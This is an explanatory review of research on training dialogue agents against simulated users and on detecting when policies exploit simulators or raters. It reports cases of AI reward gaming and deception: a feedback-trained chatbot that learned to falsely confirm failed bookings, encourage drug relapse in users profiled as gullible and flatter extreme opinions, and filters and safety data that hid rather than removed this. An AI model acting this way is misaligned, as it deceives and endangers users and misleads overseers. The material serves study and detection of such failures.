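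Deriu and colleagues did not test a solution and wrote that none was known. They mention other researchers' suggestion to combine several metrics. ATT was the only metric that did not reward copying, but the reply it scored highest on DailyDialog was a jumble of exclamation marks and swear words, which a fluency metric would presumably reject. However, combining metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses. The combined USR score still rated copied conversations well above human replies.

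Their training objective also lacked the supervised updates and KL penalties that other researchers use to keep a policy close to human language. In one run, a single reply went from almost never appearing to making up 94% of all replies, while the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92. A KL penalty would discourage such a collapse, but it wouldn't make the metric a more accurate measure of relevance.

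### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with language models playing the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They wanted to know what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their main policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to avoid harmful replies.

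Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Instead of using the single number that the model wrote, the researchers averaged over the probabilities it gave to all ten:

r = Σₖ k · p(k), for k from 1 to 10

If the model gave 60% probability to a rating of 8 and 40% to a rating of 6, the reply scored 7.2. A conversation with two replies scored the average of both. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers used this indirect method because models were very bad at following an instruction to press the buttons only occasionally, as people do.

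The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes replies from the first group more likely and those from the second less likely. The updated policy then held new conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising. The study covered four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
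| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim success, talk the user out of booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

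The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### How a small minority became a target

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, since many people would prefer honest advice. They divided the simulated users in these chats into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' profiles described them as independent, and the rating model received different instructions for them.

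Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. The researchers tested a model from a run with 10% gameable users on two versions of an invented restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking a little to get through the week. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, but warned him about the consequences of a relapse when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

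A simple calculation shows why a small group can be enough. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by g points and lowers anyone else's by l points. If p is the probability that a particular user is gameable, given everything the policy can see, encouragement raises the expected rating when

p · g > (1 − p) · l, which means p > l / (g + l)

If encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers any other user's, it raises the expected rating only when the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable. When the policy can't tell users apart, that probability is 2% for everyone, so encouragement lowers the expected rating. If the profile identifies gameable users perfectly, the probability is 100% for them, and encouraging them raises the expected rating however few they are.

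The method of choosing examples may also have contributed to the gaming. Only 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs up. If the program ranked all conversations together and gameable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples.

The result therefore depends heavily on how reliable the cue is. Suppose a trait appears in 90% of gameable users and 5% of others. If 2% of all users are gameable, only 27% of users with the trait are gameable, so encouraging them would still lower the expected rating if gains and losses were equal. Real users seldom come with a profile that sorts them perfectly, but a long conversation or a stored history could supply several cues.

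Williams and colleagues ran further experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, varying the cue that distinguished them. In one, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned this arbitrary rule faster than one based on descriptions of gullible people, perhaps because the original model was more cautious with users who seemed gullible. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

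The researchers also asked trained models to write out private reasoning before answering. In this reasoning, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case, the model also mentioned validating his beliefs to keep him coming back. This may not be evidence of a deliberate plan, because the researchers had repeatedly prompted the model to look for deeper motives. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

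### Safeguards that failed

The first safeguard was to mix conventional safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the models looked safer than they were. Even without this safeguard, the tests often showed little change after training on user ratings. When only 2% of users in the therapy-style chats were gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's.

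The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to find harmful conversations before each update. In three versions, Williams and colleagues had it judge conversations by a plain instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and removed those that failed. In a fourth version, they kept the failed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best overall.

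In the booking task, filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The policy instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception, but it let many of these conversations through.

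Filtering failed differently in the therapy-style and political conversations. GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the openly harmful replies, and the remaining examples were much milder, but the policy still learned to produce harmful replies from these borderline cases. This is probably because the highest-rated conversations that passed the filter were often closest to its limit, so each update moved the policy further in that direction.

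These experiments date from 2024 and used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, so they don't show how often current assistants would behave this way. According to Naous and colleagues, Abdulhai and others (2025) used a related method, in which a judge scores each turn, to try to reduce deception. But a study from January 2026 again found that blocking one way of gaming a rater led a policy to use others, this time in harmless small talk.

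### Imitated speakers and a small judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained models to predict what a person would write next in a DailyDialog conversation. The simulated speaker was therefore the policy, and a separate model was the rater. Both were copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters.

The judge compared the policy's line with the one the person had written. It gave up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 point for including all the information in the person's line. One version of the policy wrote out its reasoning before replying, and another replied directly.

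The policies' rewards rose to about 1.8 and 1.4 out of 2, but their dialogue became less humanlike. They wrote very long replies, repeatedly affirmed what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and copied recent turns word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policies then learned other tricks.

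The scoring rule is partly at fault. Suppose the real line contains one of five facts, each equally likely. A reply that mentions one of them has a 20% chance of being complete, while a reply that mentions all five is certain to be. A careful person applying the completeness rule would also give the long reply full marks, but would probably give it a low mark for similar meaning. The small judge's failure to do so is a weakness of the judge itself.

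The same tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Gandhi and colleagues didn't use it for training, because of its cost and rate limits. A policy trained against Claude could have found tricks that worked on Claude, so the comparison doesn't show that a stronger judge would have prevented the problem.

Gandhi and colleagues checked their scoring before training. Claude's scores for meaning and completeness correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on 50 samples, and the small judge's scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's on 100 samples. This is only limited evidence that the small judge agrees with people. If both correlations were exactly 0.5, the correlation between the small judge's scores and human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

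They compared judge-based training with two methods that use the real human line y directly. The first is ordinary imitation. The second lets the model write private reasoning z about the conversation x, and maximises the right-hand side of

log p(y | x) ≥ E_z[ log p(y | x, z) ]

The model gets more reward for a line of reasoning that makes the person's actual words more probable. Padding the reply doesn't increase the reward, because the reward doesn't depend on a reply that the model writes. Training also directly increases the probability of the person's words after each line of reasoning.

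| Training | Mean log probability of human lines | Preferred over the human line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Human lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

For the last column, two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real lines, without knowing which was which. A score of 50% means they liked both equally. The judge-trained models won no comparisons, which is much stronger evidence of gaming than a rising reward alone. The difference between the two methods that used human lines is too small to be reliable with so few samples.

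Reasoning helped in one case, but with the judge it raised the reward while making the model a much worse fit to what people write. Using such a model to simulate users would mean training an assistant with a talkative, overly accommodating partner.

### The user's own rating or a separate judge's

The simulated users of Naous and colleagues privately rate the assistant before each message, and these ratings can serve as the reward. To compare them with a separate judge's ratings, the researchers trained an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters in several ways. The simulated users had 4 billion parameters, and the judge was a prompted Qwen model with 14 billion.

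The table shows the share of requirements the assistants met on WildBench, the collection of real requests that Suh and colleagues also used.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training with a simulator | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned on messages and ratings | Separate judge | 41.1% |
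| Fine-tuned on messages and ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

The simulated user's own ratings worked about as well as the judge's. The differences of 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points are too small to show which source was better, since scores for the same assistant varied by up to about 1 point between samples. Using the user's ratings took much less computation. A smaller judge would also have reduced computation, but an early test with a 3-billion-parameter judge brought very little improvement.

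Naous and colleagues also compared simulated ratings with people's ratings of 909 conversations about mathematics and writing documents. For the 4-billion-parameter models, the rank correlation was 0.24 with prompting and 0.38 after fine-tuning. On the document tasks alone, it was only 0.07 with prompting. Yet an assistant trained on the prompted model's ratings scored within 1 percentage point of the best one on WildBench. The benchmark may not be sensitive to the differences between the assistants, or a rough signal may be enough for an assistant with so much room to improve at the start.

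Users praised or criticised the assistant in only about 15% of the turns, so the better-trained ratings still come largely from Gemini 3.1 Pro's guesses at how satisfied users were from neutral messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored the final WildBench test, so the scores may favour an assistant trained on ratings that imitate Gemini's own.

These results show that the assistant got better at following requests, but they don't rule out gaming. WildBench checks whether a reply meets a list of requirements, so it could miss that an assistant had also learned to flatter its users. The table also doesn't show whether the simulated ratings kept rising after the assistant had stopped improving, which would suggest gaming.

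A user's rating and a judge's rating can also take different things into account. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to consider only problems that the user could notice. This makes the simulated user more realistic, but it means a convincing lie about a booking should receive a good rating. A separate judge with access to the booking tool's records could mark the lie down, although Williams and colleagues found with their filter that access isn't sufficient.

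### Approval that people would also give

Some of these policies clearly relied on quirks of the rater. No reasonable person would keep giving the highest rating to the same question about a car, and people never preferred the judge-trained speakers to the real ones. In Williams and colleagues' advice task, simulated users who took up a harmful activity had a good experience and then tended to rate the chatbot more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

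The false booking confirmation is different because it could also fool a real customer, who can't see that the booking failed either and might well press thumbs up before finding out. The problem is therefore that the rating is requested too early. Requesting it after the customer arrived at the hotel would reverse the incentive.

Flattery and encouragement probably work on some people, but these simulations don't measure the size of the effect. Williams and colleagues created the gameable users themselves, much as Efstathiou and Lemon made their trading opponent gullible. Their experiment shows that training can find and exploit such people if they exist and the policy can recognise them, but not how common they are. If encouragement works on 2% of real users and 20% of simulated ones, most of the reward it earns in simulation comes from having too many such users in the simulated population.

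Williams and colleagues did not run tests on real users, partly for ethical reasons. Instead, they cite a study by Wen and others (2024) in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier targets than paid evaluators, because users reveal personal details during the conversation, while a chatbot usually has no information about the evaluator who will score its reply.

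Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. The company behind one of these platforms had published a method for increasing engagement. They suggest that this method could have contributed to the harmful replies, but they have no evidence that it did.

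## How exploitation is detected

A policy's reward can rise because it serves people better or because it has found a weakness in its simulator, and the training curve looks the same in both cases. Developers can tell the two apart by comparing the policy's progress with several partners and then testing an explanation for any difference:

1. Save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, before training starts and at regular intervals afterwards.
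2. Score the checkpoints with the training partner, with simulators built in other ways and, for a few checkpoints, with people.
3. Compare how much the policy's score has risen with each partner since the start.
4. Read the transcripts from the stage of training where the scores diverge.
5. Change the suspected quirk in the simulator and see whether the policy's advantage disappears.

### What each step can show

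Testing checkpoints saved during training shows when a problem began, which testing only the final policy can't do. If a policy's score with its training partner keeps rising after its scores with other partners have peaked, the later training probably taught it something that works only with its training partner. The agent trained with a low-temperature simulator in the LOGIGEN experiment followed this pattern.

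For a partner P, the gain at checkpoint k is

G_P(k) = J_P(π_k) − J_P(π₀)

where π₀ is the policy before this training and J_P is its average score with that partner. Some partners are easier for every policy, and subtracting the starting score removes most of that difference. It doesn't help when a score starts near its maximum, because little room is left for a gain. The comparison also requires the same tasks and the same scoring rule for every partner.

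| Training partner | Other simulators | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | Gain | Real improvement, perhaps with some exploitation |
| Gain | Gain | No gain | A quirk that the simulators share, or a flaw in the scoring |
| Gain | No gain | Gain | The other simulators are unrealistic or unusually demanding |
| Gain | No gain | No gain | Exploitation of the training partner, or habits that suit only that partner |
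| No gain | No gain | No gain | Training failed |

Only tests with people can show whether a policy has really improved or is exploiting a quirk that the simulators share, but these tests need many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 85%, a developer needs nearly 700 conversations per checkpoint. It therefore makes sense to test only a few checkpoints with people, such as the first, the last and the one that scored best with other simulators.

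Transcripts can suggest what the policy has learned. The most useful ones show the policy doing the same task with two different partners, because a reader can look for the turn where the partners react differently to the same kind of message. But a pattern seen in a few dozen conversations may be a coincidence, so readers should state it precisely and then count how often it occurs in transcripts they haven't read.

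Correcting a suspected quirk in the simulator tests whether the policy's advantage depends on it. In the invented negotiation, making the simulator walk away as often as people do removed the advantage of insisting, but correcting only how readily it yields did not. An advantage that survives one correction may therefore depend on another quirk as well.

This test can't show that people lack the quirk. A good tutor would also lose its advantage if the simulated student stopped answering questions, even though real students do answer them. The developer still needs evidence of how people react in the same situation.

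Retraining the policy with the changed simulator instead tests whether the quirk led the policy to learn the habit. The experiments with a selfish negotiating partner and with simulators at different temperatures used this method. Retraining takes longer, and the new policy may replace the old exploit with another.

### Three models of the same travellers

*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) presented the first systematic cross-partner tests. Before then, many researchers had reported that their policies beat hand-designed ones, but only in tests with the training partner.

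The researchers fitted three user models to 697 dialogues that 97 people had held with four hand-designed travel-booking systems:

- The bigram model chooses the user's next act using only the system's latest act.
- The Levin model allows only certain pairs of acts. If the system asks for a date, for example, the user supplies it with some probability and may add other details.
- The Pietquin model extends the Levin model with a simple goal, a memory and a measure of satisfaction.

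A policy then trained with each model for 100,000 cycles. It had to obtain and confirm the origin, destination, date and time of a flight. In the tests, the system earned 25 points for obtaining each detail and another 25 when the user confirmed it. Each system action subtracted 1 point.

| Policy | Partner | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with bigram model | Bigram model | 129.9 | 6.0 |
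| Trained with bigram model | Pietquin model | 62.9 | 14.3 |
| Best hand-designed system | People, in the recorded dialogues | 108.2 | 4.3 |

The policy trained with the bigram user model appeared to beat the best hand-designed system by 20% when tested with that same model, but its score fell by half with the Pietquin model. The policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin models did well with all three user models. The three policies' scores did not differ significantly when tested with the bigram model, so testing with that model alone would not have revealed the problem.

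The policies' choices explained the result. In many situations, the bigram policy confirmed a detail only by mentioning it in passing, without asking a question. In the recorded dialogues, such a mention usually came with a question and the user replied, so the bigram model had learned to reply to the mention itself. The other two models seldom replied to a mention alone, so the policy wasted turns waiting for an answer. Schatzmann and colleagues didn't rerun the test with a bigram model that stayed silent after such mentions, which would have confirmed the explanation.

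The cross-partner tests missed a larger fault, which the researchers found by examining the policies. As described earlier, all three policies tended to ask for every detail at once. On average, they requested more than 90% of the missing details in each situation, while the hand-designed systems requested between 24% and 43%.

They also tried to check the policies against the recorded human dialogues. For each recorded dialogue, they calculated how closely the system's actions matched the new policy's preferences:

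Sim = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1 / (1 + bᵢ)

Here n is the number of system actions, and bᵢ is the number of alternatives that the new policy rates above action i. An action that the policy ranks third adds 1/3 to the sum. If the policy is good, dialogues with high similarity should also have high scores. The correlation between similarity and score was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy.

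The paper treats the last figure as statistically insignificant because it is below 0.195. That threshold fits a sample of about 100, but the test used 643 dialogues, for which the threshold would be about 0.08 if the dialogues were independent. The order of the three policies is still informative, though the method can't evaluate a strategy that never occurs in the recordings, such as asking for everything at once. Easy calls may also have both high scores and the kind of actions the policy prefers.

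### A neural simulator, an agenda and people

*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) tested restaurant-search systems with human users, which the earlier experiment had not done. One of its two simulators followed a hand-written agenda. The other, a neural network trained on 1,609 human dialogues, replied in ordinary language.

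They trained five policies with each simulator and tested each policy in 1,000 dialogues with every simulator. They did this for policies trained on 1,000 dialogues and for policies trained on 4,000. The table gives average success rates.

| Training partner | Training dialogues | Success with neural simulator | Success with agenda simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1,000 | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Neural | 4,000 | 96.6% | 94.0% |
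| Agenda | 1,000 | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| Agenda | 4,000 | 45.5% | 99.5% |

Checkpoints can reveal when a policy improves with the simulator it was trained on but gets worse with another. Kreyssig and colleagues found that further training with a neural simulator raised policies' success with that simulator by 1.2 percentage points and lowered their success with the agenda simulator by 3.3. The pattern held for all five random starting points. They suggest that the policies had learned to exploit the neural simulator's shortcomings, but they don't identify a particular exploit, so the policies may simply have become too specialised.

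The policies trained with the agenda simulator looked much worse, succeeding in almost every dialogue with that simulator but in fewer than half with the neural one. The researchers then tested four policies with people on Mechanical Turk, using 250 dialogues per policy. After each dialogue, the person judged whether it had succeeded.

| Training partner | Training dialogues | Reason for selection | Success with people |
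|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 4,000 | Best with neural simulator (98.0%) | 91.8% |
| Neural | 1,000 | Best with agenda simulator (99.9%) | 93.4% |
| Agenda | 4,000 | Best with neural simulator (71.5%) | 90.0% |
| Agenda | 4,000 | Best with agenda simulator (99.9%) | 88.5% |

The cross-partner test correctly predicted which training partner would produce better policies, but it greatly exaggerated the difference. One agenda-trained policy succeeded in 71.5% of dialogues with the neural simulator and 90.0% with people. With people, the two neural-trained policies together succeeded 3.4 percentage points more often than the two agenda-trained ones. The margin of error is about 3.6 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

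The neural simulator may have been unusually difficult for policies that hadn't trained with it. It produced sentences that a program had to translate into dialogue acts, whereas the agenda simulator supplied the acts directly. Simulated users also had to change their goals when no restaurant matched, while everyone in the human test had an achievable goal.

Within each pair, the policy chosen for its score with the other simulator did about 1.5 percentage points better with people. This is a reason to choose checkpoints this way, but the differences are too small to be reliable.

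### Signs in the transcripts

Simple counts can help a developer decide which transcripts to read. No fixed value separates a healthy policy from a degenerate one, so the counts are most useful when compared across checkpoints or with counts from people playing the same role.

One count is the share of a policy's sentences taken up by its three commonest ones:

C₃ = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) / N

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of times those sentences occur, and N is the total number of sentences. Names, prices and dates should first be replaced with placeholders, so that two offers that differ only in price count as the same sentence. In He and colleagues' experiment, one negotiator had a share of 81.6%. A good booking system can also have a high share, since it may need to ask for a travel date in every call. Small samples inflate the share too, so the samples being compared should be the same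 size. A low share doesn't rule out exploitation, because a policy can rephrase one demand many times.

A program can detect rephrased demands by converting each message into its terms, such as "two hats and the ball", and calculating what share of a policy's offers after a refusal repeat its previous offer. This gives a false alarm when a shop has fixed prices, when the other side misunderstood the offer or when the original offer was already fair. Parsing errors can also cause a small concession to be counted as a repetition.

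The agreement rate shows whether a policy earns more by losing deals. If a failed negotiation scores 0, then

average score = agreement rate × average score per deal

If a negotiator raises its score per deal from 6 to 8 points while its agreement rate falls from 80% to 55%, its average score over all negotiations falls from 4.8 to 4.4, counting failed ones as zero. The agreement rate can also mislead. A high rate can mean that the policy gives everything away. A low rate isn't always a fault, because walking away is right when no deal would benefit both sides, and people in a test who have nothing at stake may refuse offers they would accept in real life.

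A stubborn policy often produces long conversations, so developers should record the average number of turns and how often conversations reach the turn limit. They should calculate the average separately for successes and failures, because people who leave early can make a tiresome policy look efficient. Longer conversations aren't necessarily worse, since a policy may have learned to ask useful questions.

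Simulated conversations can be unrealistic even when their length is normal. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated and human customers took similar numbers of turns and wrote messages of similar length. But the simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often.

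Perplexity can reveal changes in wording. For N words, it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

A developer can measure the trained policy's error in predicting human messages, or a separate language model's error in predicting the policy's messages. A rise in the first error may only mean that the policy now makes different decisions from people, as Lewis and colleagues pointed out. The second error can cause a false alarm when the policy uses specialised vocabulary, and it will be misleadingly low if the policy repeats one common sentence. Neither measure detects an ordinary sentence with a private meaning. Detecting one requires the test with a new listener that researchers used to study language drift.

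### When the second simulator is no better

The early experiments show two ways a cross-partner test can mislead. The user models of 2005 all tolerated too many questions, so testing a policy against them did not reveal that it asked too many. The neural simulator of 2018 made some policies look far worse than they were with people.

The same problems affect simulated users built on language models. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer in 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of simulator alone can shift a policy's score by almost 9 percentage points.

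Simulators can also err in opposite directions. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with the people in 3,866 real customer-service conversations. About 51% of the real customers left their contact details. When general-purpose language models played the customers, the share ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%. A persuasive policy trained with a model at the high end of that range would look useless with one at the low end, whether or not it worked on people. Averaging the two scores wouldn't help, because there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

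To check whether a second simulator can detect a given exploit, a developer can pair the simulator with a deliberately bad policy, such as one that never changes its demand. If that policy scores well, the simulator can't expose stubbornness. The developer can also compare the simulator's responses with those of people talking to bad systems. Google Research's *ConvApparel* randomly assigned participants to a helpful shopping agent or a deliberately unhelpful one. Such data include some of the annoyed reactions that are scarce in recordings of well-behaved systems, though a policy may still develop bad behaviour that the data don't cover.

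### How far simulated users are from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* directly compares simulated users with people. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so each task has three human conversations. The same GPT-5.2 agent served the people and 31 simulated users.

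The researchers combine six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them cover communication style, how users give information, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. For each feature within these four, they compare its average for the simulator, M, with its average for people, H:

Dice = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 if the averages are equal. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely simulated ratings of the agent match human ones.

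The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The table shows some of the differences for GPT-4o.

| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

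For very short turns, GPT-4o's Dice score is only about 7. In one task, a person identified himself with just a name and postcode, while GPT-4o, as the simulated user, wrote full sentences and said without being asked that it had forgotten the order number. The person needed eight turns for the task, compared with three for the simulator.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier, so a cross-partner test that uses several of them could repeat the same error. The agent completed fewer tasks with the four models fine-tuned to imitate people than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions, so a lower success rate does not guarantee that a simulated user is realistic.

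Telling the model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its use of polite expressions fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might succeed.

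The index has weaknesses as a test for exploitable quirks. It compares averages, so a simulator could use the right number of angry words and still give in after the fifth demand. Its word counts are crude, and the measure of reactions to errors includes turns where the agent had made no error. The agent also hadn't trained with any of these simulators, so a high index shows only that a simulator resembles people in conversations with this agent. A policy trained with the simulator may steer it into very different conversations.

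The human data have limits too. Participants played assigned roles and had no real booking to lose. The researchers kept only the conversations that a language model judged acceptable. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Careless or uncooperative participants may be poor research subjects, but removing them could also make the human customers look more orderly than real ones.

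The scoring rule can also complicate the comparison. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. If a developer scores conversations with simulated users by the database check and conversations with people by the participants' judgements, a gap between the scores may come from the change of measure. Recording both measures for the conversations with people avoids this problem.

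Average scores can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks with simulated success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the average was 50%. Most age, dialect and country groups had about 40 participants, and each person attempted four tasks. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the tasks with American participants, which seems close to the simulated average. But people succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks where simulated users had always failed, and in only 39.0% where they had succeeded 60% of the time.

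Part of this mismatch may come from how the researchers chose the tasks, since each simulated success rate is based on only five attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, and would then do better on average in a new test. Differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with one group may therefore miss harm to another.

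The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and they blamed the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%. A developer who reads only simulated transcripts could therefore spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on helping customers who misunderstand or leave out part of a request.

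### Judging a simulator by the assistant it produces

Suh and colleagues propose judging a simulator by how much people like the assistant trained with it. This tests the result developers care about, without requiring them to decide in advance which features of human conversation matter.

The study had 283 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a kind of writing, such as a blog post. The participant then chose a topic from a list, such as learning a new language as an adult, and answered a few questions about the planned text, including who its audience was. Two anonymous assistants then replied side by side for at least five turns. The participant picked the better reply each time, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

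Participants preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one, but showed no preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with a prompted simulator. They often described the assistant trained with the prompted simulator as stiff and too reliant on bullet points, though some valued its thoroughness.

Before the human study, the researchers tested the assistants with different simulators. The scores below, out of 100, come from the same two judges that supplied the training reward. Neither assistant had trained with the last simulator, which learned from chats with other AI models in a different period.

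| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

When tested with the prompted simulator, the two trained assistants seem equally good, since each gained about 20 points. When tested with either fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator gained only about 12 points, while the other gained almost 22. The cross-partner test revealed a difference that the usual test would have missed, and it ranked the two assistants in the same order as people did.

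The test was less accurate about the size of the improvement. One assistant gained 12 points with unfamiliar simulators, but people did not prefer it to the untrained one. The judges stayed the same when the simulated user changed, so any weakness in them could have inflated the scores in every row. The human study also covered only writing, whereas the simulated conversations covered many kinds of request. A stricter cross-partner test would replace the judges as well as the simulator.

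The length of the test conversations also matters. The researchers compared an assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained with a prompted simulator and real opening messages. The gap between the two assistants widened in longer conversations when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but hardly changed when the prompted simulator did. A test with only one or two turns could therefore miss much of the problem.

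The human study may understate such long-term effects. The conversation continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so each assistant often had to continue from the other's replies, and neither controlled a whole conversation. The study also included only one assistant from each kind of training, so it doesn't show how much the preference would vary between training runs.

Testing every simulator this way is expensive, and the results may not stay valid, because longer training can lead the assistant into conversations that the human data don't cover. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing for only a few turns, which leaves less time for errors to build up. But an assistant trained this way may never learn that a clarifying question can help several turns later. They also suggest periodically collecting new human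 conversations with the updated assistant and retraining the simulator on them, which brings back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.
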